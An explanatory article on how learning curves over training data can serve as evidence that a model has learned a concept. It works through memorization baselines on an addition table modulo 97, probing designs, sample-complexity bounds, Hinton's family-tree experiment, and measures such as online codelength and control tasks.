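# Learning Curves over Training Data as Evidence that a Model Has Learned a Concept

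## Learning curves, held-out data and learned concepts

In machine learning, a learning curve plots a model's performance on examples held out of its training against the amount of training data. Each point comes from a separate training run. A researcher might train a model from scratch on 10% of a dataset, then on 20%, then on 40%, and score each version on held-out examples. Scikit-learn's *Validation curves*, a guide page for the Python library, describes using the plot to find out how much a model gains from more training data. Researchers also read it as evidence about what a model has learned. If a model trains on a fifth of the cases and then gets nearly all the others right, it seems to have learned the rule behind them, since memorizing that fifth would not have been enough. Whether this inference holds depends on how the researchers produced the curve and what the held-out examples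 have in common with the training examples.

### Training, memorization and concepts

Here, a model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A neural network may have thousands or many billions of them. To train a model, a program runs it on examples with known answers and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs get further from those answers. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such shift is a training step, and a run may take hundreds of thousands of steps. The other common score is accuracy, the share of examples the model answers correctly.

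Judging a model on its training examples is a mistake. As scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* explains, a model that only repeated the answers from its training data would score perfectly there and be useless on anything new. Researchers therefore keep some examples back and use them only for scoring. In the guide's example, a classifier trains on measurements of 90 iris flowers and then gets 96% of another 60 right. Those 60 are the held-out set, which some authors call a test set or a validation set. Careful researchers keep two such sets, one for choosing settings and one for the final score.

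Memorization means storing answers to training examples in a way that doesn't help with new ones. Neural networks can memorize a great deal. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which networks with millions of parameters perfectly fitted randomly assigned labels. Those labels had no pattern to learn, so the networks can only have memorized them. When the labels were real, the same kind of network did well on new examples. A network can therefore get a perfect training score either by memorizing or by learning something that applies to new examples.

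A concept here is a rule or category that determines the right answer for cases the model has not seen, such as "the sum of the two numbers" or "noun". This definition deliberately leaves aside whether a model understands anything in the way a person does. Freeborn uses a related test, adapted from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whether a pattern in data is real. A finite description of the pattern must compress the data better than a plain list would, and it must support predictions clearly better than chance. The rule of addition meets both conditions, but a list of sums fails the first. On Freeborn's account, understanding comes in degrees, with pure memorization at the bottom of the scale.

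### The addition table modulo 97

Addition modulo 97 is a small dataset on which these ideas can be defined exactly. Each example adds two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97, so 50 + 60 = 110 gives 13. The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells, one for each ordered pair (a, b), and 97 possible answers. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on this table and others like it. For each run, they picked a fraction of the cells at random as the training set and held out the rest. They compare the task to a Sudoku puzzle because the network has to fill in the blanks.

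The network receives each number as a separate symbol with no internal structure, so nothing in the input marks 95 as close to 96, or as large. The network can learn about a symbol only from the cells in which that symbol appears. Renaming the symbols turns the table for addition modulo 96 into the table for multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo 97, so, as Power and colleagues point out, the two are the same task for the network.

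Here is the bottom-left corner of the table modulo 97, with one cell held out.

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **94** | 94 | 95 | 96 | 0 |
| **95** | 95 | 96 | 0 | ? |
| **96** | 96 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The rule gives 1 for the missing cell, because 95 + 3 is 98, and 98 less 97 is 1. A lookup table that has stored the eleven visible cells has no entry for (95, 3), so it must guess, and a guess among 97 symbols is right about once in 97 tries. The rule and the table give the same answers on the eleven visible cells, so they get the same score on those cells. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, makes the same comparison with a table modulo 5 and three stored sums.

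(A person could also fill the gap by noticing that each row is the one above it shifted by a place. To put that person in the network's position, one would have to replace the numbers with 97 unfamiliar characters and shuffle the rows and columns.)

If a network fits the table's training cells but fails on the held-out ones, a different kind of input cannot explain the failure, for two reasons. First, the held-out cells contain no unfamiliar symbols. At a training fraction of 20%, meaning that a fifth of all available examples are used for training, each number still appears in first place in about 19 training pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) makes the same point about a similar table for rearrangements of five objects, where the test set holds only new combinations of familiar elements. Second, the training and held-out cells are both random samples from the same finite table.

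The table also gives an exact baseline for memorization. Every answer occurs once in each row, so it appears in 97 of the 9,409 cells. A lookup table that gives either a random answer or a fixed default for pairs it hasn't stored will be right on 1/97 of them on average, or 1.03%. Storing more pairs doesn't improve its accuracy on the rest. The arithmetic for four training fractions follows.

| Training fraction | Training pairs | Held-out pairs | Held-out pairs right by luck | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on the whole table |
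|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,882 | 7,527 | about 78 | 1.03% | 20.8% |
| 40% | 3,764 | 5,645 | about 58 | 1.03% | 40.6% |
| 60% | 5,645 | 3,764 | about 39 | 1.03% | 60.4% |
| 80% | 7,527 | 1,882 | about 19 | 1.03% | 80.2% |

The last column is the reason for scoring only on held-out pairs. A researcher who scored the lookup table on all 9,409 cells would see a handsome rising curve and could mistake it for learning. On held-out pairs the curve is flat. (The split in the first row is the one that *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses for its networks.)

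Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, built such a lookup table for addition modulo 113. It stored 3,830 pairs and gave a fixed default answer for the other 8,939. Over five random splits, it got between 68 and 81 of the unstored pairs right (0.76% to 0.91%), compared with an expected 1/113 (0.88%).

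Trained networks can also fit their training data without generalizing. Power and colleagues trained networks on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 and found no generalization within the number of training steps they allowed, even when the networks trained on 95% of the table. They judged that the networks had memorized the training set. They tested only one training procedure and one limit on steps, so a longer run or another network might have found the rule.

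The baseline of 1/97 applies to a pure lookup table, which treats each ordered pair as unrelated to the others. A table that ignored the order of a and b could answer (95, 3) from a stored (3, 95). This is an example of shared structure, which is any relation that lets a model work out a held-out answer from training examples, whether or not it has the concept.

### Learning curves and training trajectories

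Viering and Loog (2021) formally define the learning curve in *The Shape of Learning Curves*. Let A be a learning procedure, Sₙ a training set of n randomly drawn examples, and R the expected loss of the resulting model on new examples. The learning curve is the average of R(A(Sₙ)) over many draws of Sₙ, plotted against n. Averaging matters because a single draw can be lucky or unlucky. In practice, researchers have to estimate the curve from a finite dataset. One method Viering and Loog recommend is to train on a random set of the desired size, test the model on the remaining examples, and repeat. Power and colleagues did this with three runs for each dataset size in most of their experiments.

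A training trajectory plots accuracy or loss against training steps in a single run on a fixed training set, rather than against training set size. Many authors call this a learning curve too, especially in work on neural networks. The confusion is old. Viering and Loog trace learning curves to Hermann Ebbinghaus's 1885 book on memory, which reported how many repetitions a person needed to memorize strings of nonsense syllables. Ebbinghaus measured recall of the material the person had studied, which is closer to a training score than to a held-out one.

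For the addition table, the two plots differ greatly. With half of the table as training data and the standard settings of Power and colleagues, a run of 100,000 steps uses each training pair nearly 11,000 times, so moving right along the trajectory adds repetitions but no new pairs. Held-out accuracy may stay near chance long after training accuracy is perfect and then climb, a pattern known as grokking. The held-out accuracy a run reaches therefore depends heavily on when the researcher stops it.

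When a language model goes through its training text once, in batches of equal size, its trajectory and its learning curve nearly coincide. After a tenth of the steps, the model has trained on a tenth of the text, with no repeats. A separate run on that tenth alone would have received the same data.

Checkpoints from the middle of a long run only approximate finished runs on less text, because of the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the parameters. Most runs lower it gradually towards the end, and much of the improvement comes during that decline, so a mid-run model has not yet had that benefit. According to *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), a mid-run score under the popular cosine schedule therefore understates what a run planned for that amount of text would achieve. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction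 Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) also warns against treating intermediate steps as finished smaller runs.

The other condition, that each text appears once, was roughly true of some well-known models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla was trained on four of its six text sources for less than one pass, on its main web source for 1.24 passes and on Wikipedia for 3.4. The assumption is less safe now. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) trained models of seven sizes with a limited supply of distinct text, and on web text the lowest loss came after four or six passes at every size. The phrase "learning curve" in a title also doesn't establish which kind of plot a paper contains. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) use it for trajectories. They saved 222 copies of the model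 during each run, which passed over its text about six times.

A reader who mistakes a training trajectory with repeated examples for a learning curve can greatly overestimate how much data a model needs. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) trained the same image classifiers either on 5 million synthetic images once each or on 50,000 of them 100 times each. Performance on new images stayed close until the networks trained on the smaller set had almost completely fitted it. Counting every image processed as a new one could therefore lead a reader to conclude that the networks needed millions of examples, when 50,000 would have done nearly as well.

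### Three designs

Researchers plot results against the amount of data in three kinds of experiment, and a claim such as "the model needs 20% of the data" means something different in each.

In a *retraining* experiment, the whole model starts again from random parameters at each training fraction. Power and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on the addition table. The training pairs are the network's only source of information about the symbols, so the curve measures how much data this network needs, under this training procedure, to get held-out cells right. That amount depends on both the network and the procedure. Power and colleagues found that adding weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, more than halved the data needed on one task compared with most other changes they tried.

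In a *probing* experiment, the model stays fixed while a probe, a small classifier, is trained to predict some property from the model's internal activity, such as whether a word is a noun. Only the number of labelled examples given to the probe varies, so its learning curve is evidence about how accessible the property is inside the finished model. If a few dozen examples suffice, the model's activity probably already separates nouns from other words. But given enough examples, a probe can also learn the task on its own. Freeborn also stresses that a successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

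The remaining design varies the *pretraining* data, the large body of general text a language model trains on before anyone tests it for a particular skill. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) gave the same tests to models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words. This curve shows how much raw text a model needs before some feature of language can be read from the model, or before the model can do some task.

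Their study helps distinguish the two designs because it uses both. In the main comparison, each probe had its full set of labelled examples and only the pretraining varied. In another part, they trained probes on growing shares of the labelled data, from 0.1% up to half, and scored each on the next block of examples. A probe's success with 1% of its labels in that second experiment does not indicate whether 1% of the pretraining text would have been enough.

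Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a probe's score depends on both the model and the probe. As a control, they ran the same probes on untrained models with random parameters, and they credit any gain over that baseline to pretraining. On a curve fitted to their results, models pretrained on fewer than 20 million words achieved 90% of the attainable gain in probe performance. The exception was a test meant to require common sense, on which scores rose appreciably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. The 90% is measured on a scale set by the worst and best models tested, so a flattening curve means that more text stopped helping on that test, though the best model may still have made many mistakes.

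## The argument from a learning curve to a learned concept

When researchers conclude from a learning curve that a model has a concept, they rely on three premises, usually without listing them:

1. The model's held-out accuracy is higher than memorization would give.
2. A model without the concept could not have reached those held-out answers.
3. The concept came from the model, and not from training that the researchers added in order to test it.

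Premises 1 and 2 apply to all three designs. Premise 3 matters in a probing experiment, and also when researchers vary the pretraining text and then probe the model, because the probe could learn the concept from its own labelled examples. If they instead score the pretrained model directly, they don't need the premise because there is no added training. A retraining experiment doesn't need it either, because the training pairs are supposed to supply the concept.

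### Beating the memorization baseline

Premise 1 is easy to check on the addition table modulo 97. When 20% of the table is used for training, a lookup table gets about 78 of the held-out pairs right by luck, with a standard deviation of about 9. A network that got 150 right would be some eight standard deviations above that, so luck would be a very poor explanation. But 150 pairs is only 2% of the held-out set, far too few to show that the network has learned to add. It has picked up something that carries over to new pairs, perhaps a regularity in a few rows.

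Other datasets have higher baselines. If 70% of the words in a sample are not nouns, a probe that always answers "not a noun" will score 70%.

### Rival rules that give the same answers

Premise 2 is harder to establish because several rules can fit the same answers. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example with numbers modulo 19. An unknown function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which maps 0 to 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits all three observations, and it maps 0 to 9. The two rules disagree on every other input, so a single held-out example would decide between them.

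Held-out examples often don't distinguish the intended concept from other rules that fit the training data. Quinlan (1990), in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, ran FOIL, a program that searches for logical definitions, on four arrangements of blocks, two of which were arches. FOIL's definition required the left-hand block to support the lintel and not to touch the right-hand block, so it would count a lintel resting only on the left-hand block as an arch. None of the four arrangements ruled out support from one side, and more arrangements of the same kinds would not have exposed the mistake.

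Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found the same problem in much larger models. They trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. On held-out systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The simulations followed Newton's laws, but the network's accuracy was not good evidence that it had learned them. The researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The researchers found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

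The researchers got a similar result with the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones. When they trained one of these models to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the board it produced were frequently the same as on the real one. A high score for legal moves is therefore good evidence that the model has learned which moves are legal, but much weaker evidence that it keeps track of the board.

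This objection is more serious when the held-out set covers less of the concept's range. A network that gets every cell of the finite addition table right has the same input-output rule as addition modulo 97, however it computes the answers internally. For planetary motion or Othello, the held-out set is a sample from a far larger range, and the researchers tested a narrower skill than the concept they had in mind.

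### How much data a learner needs

If many rules fit the training examples, the learner needs some tendency to favour one over the others, called an inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that learning is impossible without it, using a counting argument that applies directly to the addition table. After 1,882 training pairs, 97^7,527 different tables still fit the data. For any held-out cell, each of the 97 possible answers appears in the same number of those tables, so a learner with no preference among tables does no better than the lookup table on unseen cells. Experience with earlier tables doesn't remove the need for inductive bias, because predicting the next table from previous ones is another learning problem, to which the same argument applies.

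IISc's *Lecture-06*, a set of course notes from the Indian Institute of Science, has a formula that relates a learner's assumptions to the amount of data it needs. Let H be the set of rules the learner considers, fixed before it sees any data, and suppose that the true rule is in H. The learner gets m random examples and returns a rule from H that fits all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule has an error of at most ε on new examples from the same source, provided that

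m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of rules in H. The proof is short. A rule with an error above ε gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

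For the addition table, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 mean that the learner must, with 95% confidence, get at most 94 of the 9,409 cells wrong. If it considers only rules of the form ax + by + c modulo 97, which include addition, there are 97³ = 912,673 rules, because a, b and c can each take 97 values. The bound is then (ln 912,673 + ln(1/0.05)) / 0.01 = (13.72 + 3.00) / 0.01, or about 1,672 training examples. The table below compares this number with those for two larger sets of rules.

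| Rules the learner considers | Number of rules | Examples that suffice | Compared with the full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| ax + by + c | 97³ | about 1,672 | 18% |
| All polynomials in x and y up to degree 3 | 97¹⁰ | about 4,875 | 52% |
| All possible tables | 97^9,409 | about 4.3 million | 457 times as many |

The concept is addition in every row, and only the learner's assumptions change. The last figure can exceed the number of cells because the theorem allows the same cell to appear more than once. In practice, this figure means that a learner that rules out no possible table in advance has no guarantee until it has seen nearly all of the addition table.

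A learner that meets the bound will probably succeed, but it may also succeed with far fewer examples. In the first row, three cells are enough to solve for a, b and c unless they lie on a line modulo 97, which happens in only about one in a hundred random draws. The bound is much larger because the proof allows for wrong rules that fail on barely more than 1% of cells. Here, a wrong rule agrees with the right one on at most 97 of the 9,409 cells.

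For neural networks, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. If every setting of a network with 400,000 parameters of 32 bits each counts as a separate rule, the formula requires almost 900 million examples. Networks that generalize from a few thousand must have a much narrower bias than that count suggests, though that bias is hard to specify. A small H isn't enough on its own. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that f(x) = x belongs to a set of 361 straight-line rules modulo 19, and its odd-looking rival belongs to another set of 361 rules, all beginning with x³ − 4x². The formula gives the same number for both sets, but the guarantee holds only for a set that contains the true rule.

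Two learners can also need different amounts of data to learn a concept that both can express. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, compared ways of learning concepts such as "red triangle", which combine conditions on a few attributes and ignore the rest. One learner keeps every condition that all the positive examples share. Haussler's bound on the number of examples it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of attributes. Another learner picks the shortest combination of conditions that fits the examples, and its bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. Both bounds are upper limits for any distribution of examples, so the gap might be smaller in a particular case.

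This affects premise 3, because a learner that needs few examples may already have had the concept, or may have started with assumptions that suited it. A learner restricted to rules of the form ax + by + c learns addition from three cells, even though it initially gave addition no more weight than any of the other 912,672 rules. The same two explanations are possible when a probe succeeds with few labels, which is why researchers use controls such as the untrained models of Zhang and colleagues.

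### Hinton's family trees

The argument is older than today's networks. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a small network on two invented families of 12 people each, one English and one Italian, whose family trees were identical apart from the names. Each question gave a person and one of 12 relationships, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and the network had to name everyone who fitted. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions that had answers, making 1,500 passes through them, and tested it on the other four. He did this twice from different random starting parameters, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other.

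Premise 1 is well supported here, even with so few tests. A list of the 100 training answers has no entry for the other four questions, and a lucky guess was very unlikely because Hinton counted an answer as correct only if all 24 output units, one for each person, were on the right side of 0.5. The accuracy is much less certain. Seven successes in eight independent tests would be compatible with a true rate from about 47% to nearly 100%, and these eight tests came from only two runs.

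In support of premise 2, Hinton argued that simple associations between names would have led to the wrong answers. During training, the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one, so a learner that relied on such associations would have favored the others. He also found that the network had learned features that are useful for working out who is related to whom. One internal unit distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded the person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The input didn't contain these features, because it represented each name only as a separate symbol.

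The identical trees weaken the argument. Nearly every held-out question had a counterpart about the other family in the training set. The network gave each English person an internal representation very similar to that of the matching Italian, and in all four test cases it slightly activated the corresponding person in the wrong family. Hinton rightly regarded this sharing as an achievement, since the network had to discover which people matched, but it also means that a correct answer about an English aunt could come partly from a stored answer about an Italian one. There were other shortcuts too. For example, Colin's sister Charlotte has the same two aunts as he does, so a learner that treated the siblings alike could copy her answer. With only four test questions, at a training fraction of 96%, we can't tell whether the network used such shortcuts or had a general grasp of what an aunt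 is.

Hinton wrote that one would need a general theory of how to generalize from examples to say that the training set implicitly contained the right generalizations, and he knew of no such theory. He could only show that the procedure gave sensible results in particular cases.

Later work on the same families shows how much the result depended on the learner. Quinlan gave FOIL 100 of the 104 questions, chosen at random, in each of 20 trials, and its definitions answered 78 of the 80 held-out questions correctly. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, reported that the 1986 network had trouble once more than four facts were missing. Their new method represented each person as a list of numbers and each relationship as a matrix, so that multiplying Colin by "aunt" should land near his aunts. It made no mistakes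 with 12 of 112 facts held out. (The total is higher because eight of the 104 questions have two answers, which they counted separately.)

### Failure at a small training fraction

Conversely, failure at a small training fraction does not prove that a concept is absent. The 1986 network failed with a dozen facts missing, but Paccanaro and Hinton's method succeeded with about that many missing, so the remaining facts were enough to settle the family relationships.

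The ranking of learners can also change with the task. FOIL did well on the family trees, but for two operations on lists, joining two together and reversing one, Quinlan gave it 10,261 and 4,761 examples. An earlier program had found definitions from 34 and 13. Quinlan thought FOIL would probably fail with so few, because it chooses each step by a statistical measure that is unreliable in small samples, while the earlier program could ask questions as it went. A learning curve for FOIL that stopped at 34 examples would therefore probably have shown failure on a concept that it could learn. (Quinlan had not tried to find the smallest set that would work, so the true gap may be narrower than these figures suggest.)

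A more extreme case is x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which the networks of Power and colleagues failed to learn from 95% of the table. That rule is a polynomial of degree 3, so by the bound above, a learner restricted to such polynomials would probably succeed with about half the table. The training pairs contained enough information to determine the rule, but the networks didn't learn it under that training procedure. In a probing experiment, failure could also mean that the model contains the concept in a form that the probe can't read, or can't find with so few labels.

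A model's failure is more informative when another learner succeeds at the same task. In their work on planetary orbits, Vafa and colleagues also tested a learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well, and the formula that best described its predictions was Newton's law in all five samples. The force task was therefore learnable from the right quantities, so the orbit-predicting network failed either because of what it had learned or because of how the further training used it.

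## Ways to summarize a learning curve in one number

Two learners on the same task are easy to compare if one has the better curve at every amount of data. But curves often cross, and then which learner is better depends on the amount of data. Several measures reduce a whole curve to one number, and they differ in which amounts of data they emphasize.

### Points and areas on one plot

Most of these measures use loss instead of accuracy, because loss also depends on how confident the model was. The usual choice is log loss, which is −log₂ p bits if the model gave probability p to the right answer. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and 6.6 bits if the model spreads its probability evenly over the 97 answers in the addition table.

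Let L(n) be the expected loss on a new example after training on n examples. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) showed where the common measures appear on a plot of L(n) against n. They were writing about probing experiments, but the formulas for these measures work for any learning curve.

| Measure | Formula | Place on the plot | What the researcher fixes |
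|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at a fixed size | L(n) | height of the curve at n | n |
| Online codelength | L(0) + L(1) + … + L(n − 1) | area under the curve from 0 to n | n |
| ε sample complexity | smallest n with L(n) ≤ ε | where the curve first comes down to height ε | ε |
| Surplus description length | sum over all n of max(0, L(n) − ε) | area under the curve and above height ε | ε |

Accuracy at a fixed size is the same vertical slice through a plot of accuracy. It is the most common summary, and a paper that reports one held-out score for one training set is using it. (The 2019 study *oLMpics* used a weighted average of the scores at several sizes.)

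A researcher could also ask how low the loss would get with unlimited data. That limit corresponds to the mutual information between the model's activity and the labels, or how much one reveals about the other. Whitney and colleagues object that this measure ignores the difficulty of learning. For example, an intercepted message in cipher has high mutual information with the enemy's plan, even if nobody can break the cipher. Also, nothing computed from the raw input can have more mutual information with the labels than the input itself, so no layer of a language model could score higher than the text it was given.

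Loss at a fixed size and online codelength both measure how well a model does with n examples. ε sample complexity and surplus description length instead fix a required loss, ε, and measure how much data the model needs to reach it, the first in examples and the second in bits.

### Online coding, block by block

Online codelength comes from a problem in communication. Alice has a set of inputs and their labels. Bob has only the inputs, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. They have agreed on a probe design, a training procedure and a seed, so they will always end up with identical probes if they train on the same data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, describe the procedure as follows:

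1. Alice sends the labels of a small first block with a code that treats all K possible labels as equally likely. Each label costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on that block. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the labels of the next block, at −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p.
3. Bob decodes those labels with his copy of the probe. Both of them then train a probe on everything sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the following block.
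4. They continue until Bob has all the labels.

If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the total is

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁),

where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. Alice never sends the probe itself, because Bob can build it.

Memorization doesn't shorten the message, because each probe encodes only labels that it did not train on. Grünwald calls this kind of scheme "honest" for this reason in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004). He also shows that the codelength is the sum of the log losses over successive predictions.

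Suppose, for example, that Alice sends the 9,409 answers of the addition table modulo 97 in five blocks. One learner is a lookup table, which gives all 97 answers equal probability for any pair it has not stored, so every label takes 6.6 bits to send. The other is a hypothetical network that learns nothing useful from 10% of the table, gives the right answer a probability of one half after training on 20%, and then improves quickly.

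| Block | Labels | Lookup table, total bits | Network, bits per label | Network, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 941 | 6,211 | 6.6 | 6,211 |
| 10–20% | 941 | 6,211 | 6.6 | 6,211 |
| 20–40% | 1,882 | 12,421 | 1 | 1,882 |
| 40–80% | 3,763 | 24,835 | 0.1 | 376 |
| 80–100% | 1,882 | 12,421 | 0.01 | 19 |

The lookup table needs about 62,100 bits and the network about 14,700. About 85% of the network's bits encode the first fifth of the table, before the network has learned anything. Online codelength therefore depends heavily on how early the curve falls, while a score at 80% of the table would show only that the curve had fallen by then.

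A learner that considers only rules of the form ax + by + c would do far better. Alice, sending one label at a time, would need 6.6 bits for each of three cells that do not lie on a line, and no bits for the rest. The total of 19.8 bits is log₂ 97³, the number of bits needed to pick one of the 97³ rules the learner considers. In this case, the codelength measures how much information the labels had to add to the learner's assumptions.

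Researchers usually double the size of each successive block, because training a new probe for every label would be too slow. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 25%, 50% and 100% of the data. The last probe that contributed to the total was therefore trained on half the labels and encoded the other half.

### Part-of-speech probes and random tags

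Voita and Titov were responding to a problem with probe accuracy that Hewitt and Liang (2019) had demonstrated in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Both pairs worked with ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers at each of three layers. Layer 0 depends only on the word itself, and layers 1 and 2 also depend on the words around it. The probe had to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

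Hewitt and Liang's control task keeps the same sentences and the same 45 tags, but gives each word in the vocabulary a tag at random. If "cat" happens to draw the tag for a verb, it keeps that tag wherever it appears. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies. A probe can learn this task only by memorizing the tag for each word, so high accuracy on it means that the probe is able to memorize. They defined a probe's selectivity as

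selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On layer 1, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of its inputs, got 97.2% and 71.2%. Accuracy on the real task was almost identical, but selectivity, the difference between real and control accuracy, was 4.5 points for the hidden-layer probe and 26.0 for the linear probe.

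Hewitt and Liang also cut the probe's training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400. This raised selectivity on parts of speech, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random ones. When the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the smaller training sets greatly reduced its accuracy on the real task. A training size that worked well for one property was therefore too small for the other, so the researcher had to search for the right size for each.

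Online codelength avoids that search by adding up the losses at all the training-set sizes. Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's data, which contains 950,028 labelled words, and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. They compared the real and control tasks at each layer of the model being probed.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Codelength, real | Codelength, control |
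|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to send. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten had a shorter codelength (fewer bits to send) for the real tags. Codelength also varied less with the seed than accuracy did. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% vs. 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% vs. 97.48%), while the codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart.

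Accuracy and codelength measure different things at layer 0, although Voita and Titov describe accuracy as wrong there. In the control task, a word's random tag depends only on the word, so a probe that has seen enough words can get nearly all the tags right. A real tag often depends on the sentence. "Walk" can be a noun or a verb, but its layer 0 representation is the same in both cases. With plenty of training data, the control task is therefore more predictable at that layer, but its codelength shows that the probe had to learn it almost word by word.

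The control task has weaknesses too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a probe with no learned parameters can solve it by returning the stored tag for any word in its training set and the most common tag for any other word. Its error rate is the share of new words multiplied by the share of tags that are not the most common one. The learning curve for the control task therefore depends largely on how soon words recur in the text. The tag for a word's first appearance takes many bits to encode whatever the model's activity contains, which explains some of the gap between 173 and 302 kilobits. The rest comes from similarities between words, which a probe can use to guess the real tag of a word it has never seen.

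Subtracting control accuracy also removes more than the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested three probing methods on a pretrained model and on one with random parameters, and all three did much worse on the control task with the random model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, probably because some models make it easier to tell which word is present. Hewitt and Liang's results are consistent with this. Their linear probe was slightly less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1 (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0), and they suggested that word identity is harder to read from layer 2.

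### A parity rule and two curves that cross

Online codelength has a different weakness, which is that its ranking can change with the size of the dataset. Accuracy at a fixed size has the same problem. Whitney and colleagues show this with a rule about parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. Each input x is a list of d bits. A hidden list s picks out some of the positions, and the label is 1 if x has an odd number of ones in those positions and 0 otherwise. A probe receives one of two things:

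- *A noisy label*, which is the right answer except that it is flipped at random in some fixed share of cases.
- *The raw data*, which is x itself.

Let d be 20, and let the noisy label be right 90% of the time. A probe that repeats the noisy label is 90% accurate with no training, and more data won't improve its accuracy.

The accuracy from raw data takes a short calculation. Suppose that the n training inputs are linearly independent, so that none of them is a sum of others modulo 2. If the learner adds two inputs modulo 2, their labels add in the same way, so it can work out the label of every input that is a sum of training inputs. There are 2ⁿ such sums among the 2²⁰ possible inputs. For any other input, half of the hidden lists that still fit the data give each label, and the learner can only guess. Its accuracy is therefore

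2^(n−20) + ½(1 − 2^(n−20)) = ½ + ½·2^(n−20).

| Independent examples | Raw data | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 50.05% | 90% |
| 15 | 51.6% | 90% |
| 18 | 62.5% | 90% |
| 19 | 75% | 90% |
| 20 | 100% | 90% |

After 19 examples, only two hidden lists are still possible, but they give different answers on half of all inputs. The 20th example rules out one of them. (With random examples, some of which are redundant, the learner needs between 21 and 22 on average.) A researcher with 19 examples would conclude that the noisy label is the better input, and would reverse that conclusion after one more example.

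The ranking by codelength takes longer to reverse. From raw data, each of the 20 independent labels takes one bit to encode and later labels take none, so the total never exceeds 20 bits. With the noisy label, each label takes 0.469 bits, the average log loss for predictions made with 90% confidence that are right 90% of the time. This total is 9.4 bits after 20 labels and passes 20 bits only at the 43rd. Between 20 and 42 examples, the noisy label therefore has the shorter codelength, even though the raw data already gives perfect predictions.

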